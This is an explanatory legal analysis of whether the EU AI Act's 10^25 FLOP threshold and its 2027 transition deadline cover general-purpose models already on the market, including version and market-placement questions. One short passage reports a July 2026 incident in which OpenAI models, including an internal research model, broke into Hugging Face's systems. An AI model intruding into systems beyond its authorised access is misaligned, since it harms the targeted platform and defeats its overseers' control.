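# Does the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold apply to models already on the market?

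## What is the 10^25 threshold, and why ask about existing models?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in every member state and binds companies based elsewhere if they supply the EU market. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications, and are stricter for more dangerous uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels, from minimal risk to banned practices. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which firms build such products. If training one of these models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider takes on extra duties.

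This threshold applies to models already on the market as well as to new ones. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It is harder to say what this means for a particular model from 2023 or 2024, in large part because of the definitions.

### The terms

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Large language models are the standard example. The Act distinguishes the model from products built on it. GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT, the chatbot through which many people used it, is a system built on top of the model.

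The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no figures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), or "the Guidelines", give a rule of thumb: a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. This figure is a hundred times lower than the systemic-risk threshold and is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather falls outside Chapter V because its range of tasks is too narrow. Computation alone therefore never puts a model in the systemic-risk class, and the presumption would not apply to a weather model even if its training took 10^26 operations.

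FLOP is short for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It typically rises in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples. The count is cumulative, so it includes later fine-tuning as well as the main training run. A processor that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand of them working together would take less than twelve days.

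The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or commissions one, and uses its own name or brand when placing it on the market. This applies even if the model is free. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is still the provider. Placing on the market means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether as a download, through a cloud service, inside a chatbot, or through an application programming interface (which lets other software send requests to the model). In the Commission's view, it can also include internal use if the provider needs the model to deliver a service to others. Because a model can be first supplied only once, it has a single date of placing on the market, and that date determines whether it counts as an existing model.

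*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the term "systemic risk" to banking, where it means the danger that failures spread from one institution to the next until a whole system breaks down. Article 3(65) of the AI Act ties it instead to the model itself. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that use the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission describes it more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

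### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the current wording of the two routes into the class. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), it belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it. The Commission considers factors such as the model's training data, its number of business and end users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

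The 10^25 figure appears in Article 51(2) and applies only to the first route. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has high-impact capabilities, which means it treats the model as having them until somebody shows otherwise. The Commission does not have to test the model or issue a decision first. On the Commission's reading, the model belongs to the class from the moment it meets the condition, and the provider has to supply any evidence to the contrary.

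A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, such as 8 × 10^24, can still be classified as a model with systemic risk, either by a Commission decision or because it has high-impact capabilities. Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can block. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

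### Why the legislator chose compute

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the legislator's reasons for the threshold. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law; they guide interpretation but impose no duties.) Systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, but the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release, once others have begun to work with it. The legislator therefore wanted something measurable earlier, and at the time compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Recital 112 adds that compute is also practical to use, because developers reserve computing capacity long before a large training run and so can tell in advance whether they will exceed the threshold.

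This reasoning suits a model in development much better than one released in 2023. Nobody needs to forecast the older model's capabilities, because users have had years to discover them. However, Article 51(2) makes no exception for older models.

The legislator called 10^25 an "initial threshold" and expected to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improved. Hacker and colleagues argue that gains in efficiency and in reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, had undermined the test before it was properly implemented. They expect it to miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure and to catch compute-heavy models that few institutions rely on. They also observe that many language models on the market would exceed the threshold. Their criticism of compute as a test does not exempt a provider whose model is over the threshold, which remains 10^25 until the Commission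 changes it.

### What providers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has four main duties under Article 53, whose text is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- The provider keeps up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hands it over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.
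- It gives firms that build the model into their own systems the information they need to understand what the model can and cannot do.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have reserved their works against data mining.
- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. If such a model crosses 10^25, its provider must therefore meet these ordinary requirements as well as the special duties.

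Those special duties come from Article 52, which the European Commission's *Article 52* page summarises, and from Article 55, whose wording is on activemind.legal's *Article 55* page:

- The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will.
- It evaluates the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
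- It assesses and mitigates systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It tracks and documents serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It maintains adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure behind it.

### The dates

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force. |
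| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply. A model placed on the market from this day on gets no transition period. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including the power to impose fines. |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for providers of existing models. |

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties of providers of new models. The AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page calls them, and it still prefers them. Since August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, require access to a model for testing, order measures against risks, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

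The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also amended the Act's article on existing products, but did not change the paragraph on general-purpose models. Providers of existing general-purpose models still have to comply by 2 August 2027, about eight months from now.

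### Why existing models raise a question

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act was signed in June 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and sold access to it during the negotiations. It could not have planned the model's training around a threshold that was not yet law. By the time the duties began in August 2025, other developers' general-purpose models had also been in commercial use for years.

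A provider can test an old model again, write new documentation or add safeguards, but it cannot redo the training and may no longer have full records of the data. Some of the duties are also hard to apply to such a model. For example, the two-week notification period starts when a model meets the threshold. If a model met it in 2022, a literal reading would mean the period ended before the Act existed.

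The legislator chose to cover these models after two years rather than exempt them permanently or cover them from the first day. This settles the date but leaves several questions open. Providers keep updating their models, and the Act has no express rule on whether a version released in 2026 shares the original's 2027 deadline. A provider may never have recorded its compute in the way the Commission now wants it counted. It is also unclear how much the AI Office can demand for work that ended years ago, and whether it can act at all before August 2027. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Act applies to these models from 2 August 2027, but Article 111(3) requires providers to take the necessary steps by that date, which suggests that something is due earlier. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may be well behind by 2027, and its provider might argue that it no longer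 belongs in the class. Finally, a provider could object that duties triggered by past training are retroactive, which EU law permits only within limits.

The Guidelines are the main official source on several of these points. The Commission issued them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. They do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still carry weight because the Commission alone enforces Chapter V and has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that reads the Act differently may be right, but it would have to persuade the Commission or win in court. The Commission has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw the Guidelines as experience accumulates, so a provider preparing for August 2027 cannot assume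 they will stay the same.

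## Does the Act cover models trained before its rules applied?

Yes, the Act covers these models if they have reached the EU market. Chapter V applies if the provider supplies the model in the EU, regardless of when it was trained. The difficulties are in the wording of Article 111(3) and in working out when some models reached the market.

### The argument from the text

Article 51(2) sets a threshold for training computation without specifying when the training must have taken place, so a run that ended in 2022 counts the same as one that ended last month.

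The duties depend on whether a model is supplied in the EU, regardless of when it was trained. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The EU AI Act website's *Recital 97* page explains that the duties for models apply once a model is on the market. A company that trained a model in 2023 and never offered it in Europe, directly or through anyone else, generally has no duties under Chapter V, but they would all apply if it offered the same model there in 2027.

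On these provisions alone, a provider could still argue that a model it launched in the EU in 2023 is permanently exempt. The provider placed the model on the market two years before Chapter V applied, and a rule about an action normally governs only actions taken after the rule applies. EU product law often works this way. For example, a shop may go on selling toys that it lawfully bought before a new safety standard took effect.

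The analogy fails because Article 111(3) gives providers of existing models a deadline to comply, which would be pointless if they had no duties. The Court of Justice avoids interpretations that leave a provision without effect, and exempting these models would deprive all of Article 111(3) of effect.

The paragraph also refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" in general, not just the ordinary duties in Article 53, so it includes the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The European Commission reads the paragraph the same way in its Guidelines.

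### Older high-risk systems follow a different rule

The legislator knew how to exempt older products, and did so one paragraph earlier, in Article 111(2), for high-risk AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act applies to it "only if" its design changes significantly after that date. A company that leaves its recruitment software unchanged may therefore never have to make it comply. The exception is a system intended for public authorities, whose provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

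Article 111(3) does not make the deadline depend on whether the model is later modified, so a provider that has not changed its model since 2023 has the same deadline as one that has kept working on it.

The Council's presidency, which negotiated for the member states, confirmed that this was deliberate. In a note of 26 January 2024 explaining the final compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024), the presidency wrote that "every" general-purpose model already on the market would have two years to comply, "irrespective of whether there is a substantial modification or not". The note is the clearest evidence of what the negotiators thought they had agreed, though it is not law.

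The same note explains the fixed deadline for public authorities' systems. The Council had originally wanted only a substantial modification to trigger compliance, and the presidency thought it highly unlikely that such a system would go four years without one. The note gives no equivalent reason for the models. One plausible reason is that many other products are built on general-purpose models, so permanently exempting a model would have left the makers of those products without the documentation that Article 53 entitles them to.

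### How the clause entered the Act

The clause was added late in the negotiations. In autumn 2023, according to a note by the Council of the European Union (2023), negotiators had already prepared Articles 70 to 85 of the draft for political confirmation, including Article 83, the forerunner of today's Article 111. They had not yet settled the rules for general-purpose models.

On 28 November 2023, the presidency circulated a compromise on general-purpose AI models, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the present figure, and added a second presumption for any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Its articles on classification and providers' duties did not treat older models differently.

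The European Commission's revised draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), followed on 6 December, the day the final negotiations began, and lowered the threshold to 10^25. It also amended the article on dates of application so that the notification procedure for systemic-risk models would start nine months before the other rules on general-purpose models, rather than adding a transition period. It had no clause on existing models either.

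The clause appears as Article 83(3) in Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the consolidated draft. White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024) reports that the text leaked on 22 January. All 27 member states endorsed the Act on 2 February. The negotiators therefore added the clause between 6 December 2023 and 21 January 2024. They probably agreed on it in the final talks of 6 to 8 December, because the Council of the European Union described the January work as technical, meant to match the recitals to articles already agreed.

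The period did not change. The January drafts gave providers two years from the day the rules on general-purpose models began to apply, with the dates left in square brackets, and the final Act set the deadline at 2 August 2027. The presidency's note also mentions three years, counted from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, which leads to the same date. The only visible change was to the article's heading, which mentioned only AI systems in January and now also mentions general-purpose models.

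### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended Article 111 in July 2026, replacing paragraph 2 and adding a paragraph 4, according to the published text reproduced on the EU AI Act website. The website's *Article 111* page shows paragraph 3 unchanged.

Makers of high-risk systems got better terms than makers of general-purpose models. Under the old paragraph 2, a high-risk system had to be on the market before 2 August 2026 to benefit from the exemption. The cut-off is now tied to the postponed start of the high-risk rules, so a recruitment system launched next spring can still qualify, while a general-purpose model launched then has to comply from the start.

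Paragraph 4 concerns Article 50(2), which requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the four months as time for providers to adapt without disrupting the market.

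This deadline applies to systems, not to the models inside them. During the negotiations, the draft of 28 November 2023 made the model's provider responsible for marking output. The draft of 6 December moved that duty to the article on transparency for AI systems. As a result, a company that launched a model and a chatbot in 2024 had to mark the chatbot's output by 2 December 2026 but has until August 2027 to document the model.

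### Does the later deadline belong to the model or to the provider?

Article 111(3) begins with "Providers of general-purpose AI models that have been placed on the market". A company that had a model on the EU market before August 2025 could try to argue that it is one of these providers and therefore has until August 2027 to meet all its obligations under the Act, including those for models it released in 2026.

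The consequences would be odd. Suppose two companies each released a new model in March 2026, and only one of them had sold a model in the EU before. The newcomer would have to comply at once, while the established company would have another 17 months, even though it has years of experience and probably a larger compliance department.

The grammar does not require this result. The words "that have been placed on the market" describe the models, since a provider cannot be placed on the market. The main duties also arise model by model. The provider draws up technical documentation, publishes a training summary and assesses systemic risks for each model. A transition for "the obligations" therefore most naturally covers the obligations that go with the older model. The presidency's note of January 2024 likewise applied the two years to "every" model.

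The Guidelines also suggest that the transition period applies to models, not providers. In them, the European Commission expected any provider that was training or planning a systemic-risk model for release after 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date. It made no exception for companies that already had models on the market. It promised "particular consideration" only to providers that had never placed a systemic-risk model on the market. If the transition period applied to providers, established companies would have had a two-year exemption while newcomers got only this consideration.

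A few duties do apply to the company as a whole. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there, and it may write a single copyright policy for all its models. A provider with only existing models can postpone both until August 2027. If it has since released a new model, it needed a representative before that release and a copyright policy for the new model from the start. It can still postpone applying that policy to its older models.

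### Does the clause postpone the classification too?

An existing model above 10^25 FLOP could have entered the systemic-risk class on 2 August 2025, with its provider's duties starting two years later. Alternatively, the classification might not apply to existing models until August 2027.

The wording favours the earlier date. Article 111(3) sets a deadline for complying with obligations, but Article 51 only classifies models and imposes no obligations. Article 111(3) therefore does not suspend Article 51, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(2), the Regulation "shall apply" to older high-risk systems only if a condition is met, whereas under Article 111(3), providers of existing models "shall take the necessary steps" to comply, which presupposes that the Regulation already applies to them in some way.

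The European Commission's Guidelines are less clear than they first appear. They state that a provider "must comply with the relevant obligations" from the moment its model enters the class. That cannot be right for existing models before August 2027, so the Commission was evidently thinking of new models. Elsewhere, the Guidelines state that the Commission has been able to take classification decisions since 2 August 2025, and they do not exclude existing models. The Commission's FAQ, which states that the Act applies to existing models only from August 2027, is a reasonable summary of when the duties fall due, but a poor basis for arguing that existing models cannot enter the class before then.

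The answer already matters to firms that modify other companies' models. Under the Guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Often the firm cannot find out or estimate the original compute. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

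Suppose a firm used 10^23 FLOP this year to adapt an existing model that is over the threshold, without knowing how much compute the original took. If the original is already in the systemic-risk class, the firm is far below the limit for becoming a provider and has no provider duties. If existing models can't enter the class until August 2027, a lower limit applies, and the firm has exceeded it and become a provider. Starting the classification later would thus put more duties on the small firm without helping the original provider, whose duties don't apply until August 2027 on either reading. This is another reason to prefer the earlier date, though no court has ruled on the question.

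### When does a model reach the EU market?

The later deadline applies to individual models, so whether a model qualifies depends on when it was placed on the EU market. Article 3(9) defines this as the model's "first making available" on that market, so a model launched publicly in the EU before August 2025 qualifies. Models that reached the market in other ways need closer analysis.

A company that finished training a model in June 2025 and released it in September gets no transition period. A model that finished training in the same week but was released before August 2025 has two more years to comply. The European Commission said that providers that had trained a model by 2 August 2025, or were training or planning one, and expected difficulties were to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. If the model was in the systemic-risk class, they were also to give notice of the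 model by 16 August 2025. These duties applied even in the first year, when the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The request for early notification is hard to reconcile with the principle that duties begin when a model is supplied. Some of these models were not on the market in August 2025, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a provider could have argued that it had nothing to notify yet. However, Article 52(1) requires notification as soon as the provider knows that a model will meet the threshold, and that provision would be much less useful if it applied only after release.

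Only release on the EU market counts. If a company launched a model in the United States in May 2025 and in Europe in October, the model is new under the Act. A provider that relies on its own records can get this wrong, because the release date in a model's documentation may be the American one. A company that held a model back from Europe in 2025 to avoid regulatory trouble may have lost the later deadline.

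The definition sets no minimum number of customers. A paid trial with a single European customer in July 2025 could be enough, since the Commission counts copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as placing it on the market. The provider would have to show that it was supplying the model commercially, not testing a prototype.

Many models reach Europe inside another company's product. Such a model is on the market once its developer supplies it to a firm on the EU market, even if the firm needs another six months to launch its own product. For example, a model delivered to a software company in Munich in June 2025 is an existing model, even if customers first used it in December.

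A developer that supplies its model outside the EU may still count as a provider under the Act. If an American developer sells a model to an American app company, which then launches its app in Europe, the Commission considers the model to reach the EU market when the app does, with the developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the app company launches in Europe anyway, it becomes the model's provider.

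A developer can therefore have an existing model without having launched it in Europe. If the app arrived in July 2025, the model was on the EU market then, and the developer's own European launch in 2026 is not the first making available.

The Guidelines do not cover the case where a developer forbade use in Europe, an app company ignored this, and the developer later launched there itself. Read literally, Article 111(3) would give the developer the later deadline, because the model was on the EU market before August 2025. The developer would then benefit from a breach of its own terms and from a launch for which the Commission holds someone else responsible. A court might well base the developer's deadline on the date of its own launch instead.

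The Commission treats a model used only in-house as placed on the market if the company uses it for processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that handles European claims with its own unreleased model would probably meet this test.

The issue became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act's scope. She also connects the question to AI systems that help build their successors, since much of that work happens inside the laboratories.

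Recital 97 can be read either way on whether the Act covers models used only internally. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely internally, the use is not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and it does not affect people's rights. But it also provides that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. "Always" could be read as cancelling the exemption for the most capable models, so that the Act would cover a laboratory's unreleased research model. However, Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place models on the market, and a recital cannot extend an article. The safer conclusion is that a model used only for research remains outside the Act unless the company also uses it in a way that amounts to supply. Neither the recital nor the Guidelines specify whether using a model to design the next commercial one is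 "essential" for providing that product.

The Commission's broad reading of "placing on the market" can give a provider more time to comply. Suppose a company used a model internally to run a European service in June 2025 and released it publicly in October. If the internal use counted as placing the model on the market, the model is an existing one and the deadline is August 2027. The Commission could hardly reject its own test because the result suits the provider, but it could demand proof that the internal use was essential to the service and that the company released the same model in October.

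### Can each new customer count as a new placing on the market?

The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, treats each unit of an ordinary product as placed on the market separately, so each unit has its own date of first supply. Even if a manufacturer has sold the same kettle since 2020, every kettle it ships after a new safety law takes effect has to comply.

The Guidelines say to interpret placing on the market in line with the Blue Guide, which would be a serious problem for providers of existing models if every new customer counted as receiving a new product. A model on sale since 2023 would then, in practice, have lost its later deadline with its first new subscriber after 2 August 2025, and Article 111(3) would help only providers that had stopped taking new customers.

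The rule fits badly with the way companies supply models. When a customer uses a model through an application programming interface, the model stays on the provider's servers, so there is no individual item to assign a date to unless each account or request counts as a separate product. A download does create a copy, but the European Commission uses the date when the provider uploads the model to a public repository "for the first time". Nearly all its other examples contain the same phrase. Physical copies on a disk are the most like ordinary goods, but it would be strange if the same model had to comply in 2025 or in 2027 depending on the medium.

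In 2026, the European Parliament and Council addressed a similar problem for high-risk systems in Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a "type and model" before the cut-off, it may keep selling others without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Parliament and Council expressly limited this explanation to Article 111(2). A strict reader could conclude that the ordinary rule still governs paragraph 3, since the legislator could have clarified the whole article but clarified only one part.

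Silence is too weak a basis for that conclusion. High-risk systems include robots and medical devices, which companies sell one by one, so there was real doubt about which sale set the date. The doubt is much smaller for general-purpose models, because a year earlier the Commission had already tied the date to the model's first release. It would also be odd to let a manufacturer keep selling an old system with no deadline while a model's provider lost its two years to comply by signing up one more customer. An existing model should therefore keep its date however many customers join later. Article 111(3) lacks Recital 39's condition that the design be unchanged, and whether an updated version keeps the original's date is a separate question.

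### Cases and deadlines

The table assumes a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, except in the last two rows, which concern AI systems.

| Case | Later deadline? | When the provider must comply |
|---|---|---|
| First supplied in the EU before 2 August 2025 | Yes | By 2 August 2027 |
| The same model, sold to new customers after that date | Yes, on the better reading | By 2 August 2027 |
| Trained before 2 August 2025, first supplied in the EU on or after that date | No | From release, with notification due earlier (by 16 August 2025 for models already trained or planned) |
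| Released abroad before 2 August 2025, in the EU on or after that date | No | From the EU release, with notification due earlier |
| Supplied to a firm on the EU market before 2 August 2025, whose product came out later | Yes | By 2 August 2027 |
| Supplied outside the EU, in a customer's product that reached the EU before 2 August 2025 | Yes, on the Commission's reading | By 2 August 2027 |
| Supplied outside the EU, in a customer's product that first reached the EU on or after 2 August 2025 | No | From the product's EU launch; the customer is responsible if the developer had clearly excluded the EU |
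| Used in-house before 2 August 2025 for a service to others in the EU | Probably | By 2 August 2027 |
| Used purely in-house, with no essential role in a product or service and no effect on people's rights | Does not arise | Probably never, though Recital 97 leaves room for dispute |
| AI system that generates synthetic content, on the market before 2 August 2026 | Separate rule | By 2 December 2026, for the marking of output |
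| High-risk AI system on the market before the high-risk rules apply, design unchanged | Separate rule | Never, or by 2 August 2030 if intended for public authorities |

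## Do later versions of an existing model keep its later deadline?

Under the European Commission's interpretation, later versions of an existing model keep its later deadline as long as the original provider built them on the same large pre-training run. The Act has no rule on versions, and a court could treat a heavily retrained version as a new model. A different company that makes major changes to an existing model probably gets no extra time for its own version.

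### What counts as the same model

Companies train large models in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model acquires its general abilities from an enormous amount of text and other data. The company then adapts it through fine-tuning on selected examples and through reinforcement learning. It can repeat these later stages for years on the same pre-trained model and sell each result under a new name.

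Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is the same model. The Commission takes this approach because developers compress models, merge the parameters of several models, or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

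The Commission needed this concept mainly for the duties on systemic risk. Under Recitals 114 and 115, providers should manage risks and protect a model throughout its lifecycle, and a broad definition prevents them from treating that work as finished on release day. The same definition favours providers of existing models, because in paragraph 109 of the Guidelines the Commission quotes Article 111(3) and adds that it covers those models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

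The Commission's reading can give equally capable models very different deadlines. Suppose a company pre-trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and began selling it in the EU in June 2024. It then uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and training on new data, and releases the result under a new name in March 2026. Two-thirds of the computation came after the original release, and the new version may be far more capable. On the Commission's reading it is still the 2024 model, and the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. A competitor that started a fresh pre-training run in 2025 and released an equally capable model in the same week of March 2026 would have to comply at once.

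The Guidelines set no limit on how much later training a model can receive before it becomes a new one. A change of name or a gap of several years between versions does not matter either.

A new version keeps the later deadline only if it shares a pre-training run with a version that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. For example, a company that finished pre-training in May 2025 and sold an early version to European customers in July could release its main version in October and still have the later deadline.

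The rule also affects models that were below the threshold at release. The Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout a model's lifecycle. If a provider trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024 and adds 3 × 10^24 in 2026, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If the later training counts towards the threshold, the model enters the systemic-risk class as an existing model, and its provider has until August 2027 to meet the extra duties, including notification.

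Some cases are hard to classify even under the Commission's approach. If a provider trains a 2024 model on trillions of additional words, this could be further development of the old model or a second large pre-training run. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the "foundational" one that builds the model's general capabilities, which suggests that training an already capable model is further development. This argument weakens as the additional training approaches or exceeds the original run in size.

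If a provider merges a model from 2024 with one that it pre-trained in 2026, only the 2024 run has a version that was on the market before August 2025. The Guidelines do not settle which run determines the merged model's deadline. It seems safer to assume that the later run does, because it would be odd if a provider could postpone the duties for an essentially new model by adding a few old parameters.

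### The stricter rule in the draft

Three months before the final Guidelines, the Commission was considering a much stricter approach. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, open from 22 April to 22 May 2025, distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". Under its proposal, a new large pre-training run would always produce a distinct model, and further training by the same provider could also produce one if it used enough compute.

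The draft set two limits, each a third of the compute threshold for the relevant class of model. The limit for the general duties, such as documentation and the training summary, was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, because the draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 rather than the later 10^23. The limit for the systemic-risk duties was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Above that, the AI Office would presume that the change had significantly altered the model's systemic risk.

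| Situation | April 2025 draft | Final Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The provider carries out a new large pre-training run | New model | New model, by implication |
| The provider trains an old model further | New model above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the general duties and 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties | Same model, however much compute the provider uses |
| Another firm trains the model further | The firm becomes a provider above the same fixed limits, or if it knowingly takes the total above 10^25 | The firm becomes a provider above a third of the original compute, with fixed limits if it cannot know or estimate that figure |
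| Transition period | Models on the market before 2 August 2025, with no mention of later versions | The same models "throughout their entire lifecycle" |

The lower limit was very low. In its annex, the AI Office estimated that training a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A model updated using a sixth of that compute would have counted as a new model under the general duties.

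Because the two limits were so far apart, a single update could have had two deadlines. If a provider had used 10^23 FLOP to improve an existing model in 2026, the result would have counted as a new model under the documentation rules but as the existing model under the systemic-risk rules. The provider would have had to publish a training summary on release but could have left the risk assessment until August 2027. The AI Office did not state this, but it follows from applying Article 111(3) to each distinct model.

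In the example above, the company added 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about twelve times the draft's higher limit. The draft would therefore have treated the March 2026 version as a new model for every purpose. The final text instead postpones all of that version's duties by 17 months.

The AI Office had warned that this part of the draft was "especially likely to change". The Commission explained that it chose the final rule because it is difficult to separate one model from the next, but it did not discuss how the change would affect the transition period.

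### Would a court accept the Commission's reading?

Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, an August 2025 law firm analysis, says the lifecycle rule "would lend weight to an argument" that the original provider keeps the later deadline after modifying its model, unless the modification involves a new large pre-training run. The firm adds that the draft's limit no longer seems to apply to the original provider. But it considers the Guidelines incomplete on this point and advises companies to weigh all available guidance.

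Clifford Chance argues from the lifecycle rule alone. Paragraph 109 strengthens the provider's case because the Commission applies the rule directly to the transition period there. A provider can also point out that Article 111(3), unlike the paragraph on high-risk systems, has no condition about later changes, and can cite the Council presidency's January 2024 note on substantial modifications.

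That note is less helpful to providers than it looks, because the presidency was explaining that even an unchanged model would eventually have to comply. It did not address how much a provider could change a model before it became a different one.

Recital 97 supports the opposite view. It provides that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", without limiting this to modifications by other companies. The European Commission's final Guidelines quote this sentence only when discussing other companies. But the AI Office's April draft used it to explain when a provider's own changes create a distinct model, so the Commission can hardly dismiss that reading as far-fetched.

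The Blue Guide supports the stricter view too. It allows a product to count as new after "important changes or overhauls" that aim to alter its original performance, purpose or type, as much post-training does. However, it doesn't require such a product to count as new, and the Commission applies this guidance to general-purpose models only when another company makes the changes.

The most serious objection is that the transition period is meant to give time to providers that trained their models before they knew the rules and cannot go back and keep better records. A provider that trained a new version in 2026 knew the rules and could have documented its work during training. It may still lack records for the original pre-training, but that is a reason to excuse those gaps, not to postpone every duty for the new version. The Court of Justice also tends to interpret exceptions narrowly, and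 Article 111(3) is an exception to the general starting date.

A court would probably accept the Commission's approach for ordinary updates. If every correction or round of fine-tuning created a new model, providers could not maintain existing models without losing the transition period, so the clause would be of little use. The argument is much weaker for a version that received most of its training after August 2025 and can do things the original could not. For such a version, the Commission's rule depends on an interpretation that its staff had rejected three months earlier.

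For now, a provider that follows the Guidelines faces modest risk. Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, and it would struggle to fine a company for relying on its published view. But it can amend the Guidelines, and other parties may argue for the stricter reading. Firms that build on a model have the right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, and a copyright holder who wants to see a training summary would benefit from an earlier deadline. The dispute becomes less important over time, since every version must comply by August 2027. A ruling after that date would mainly decide whether a provider had broken the law before then.

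### OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. According to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*, Euractiv journalist Maximilian Henning reported that month that the model appeared to lack the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires. Whether OpenAI had to publish a summary by then depends on how it built GPT-5.

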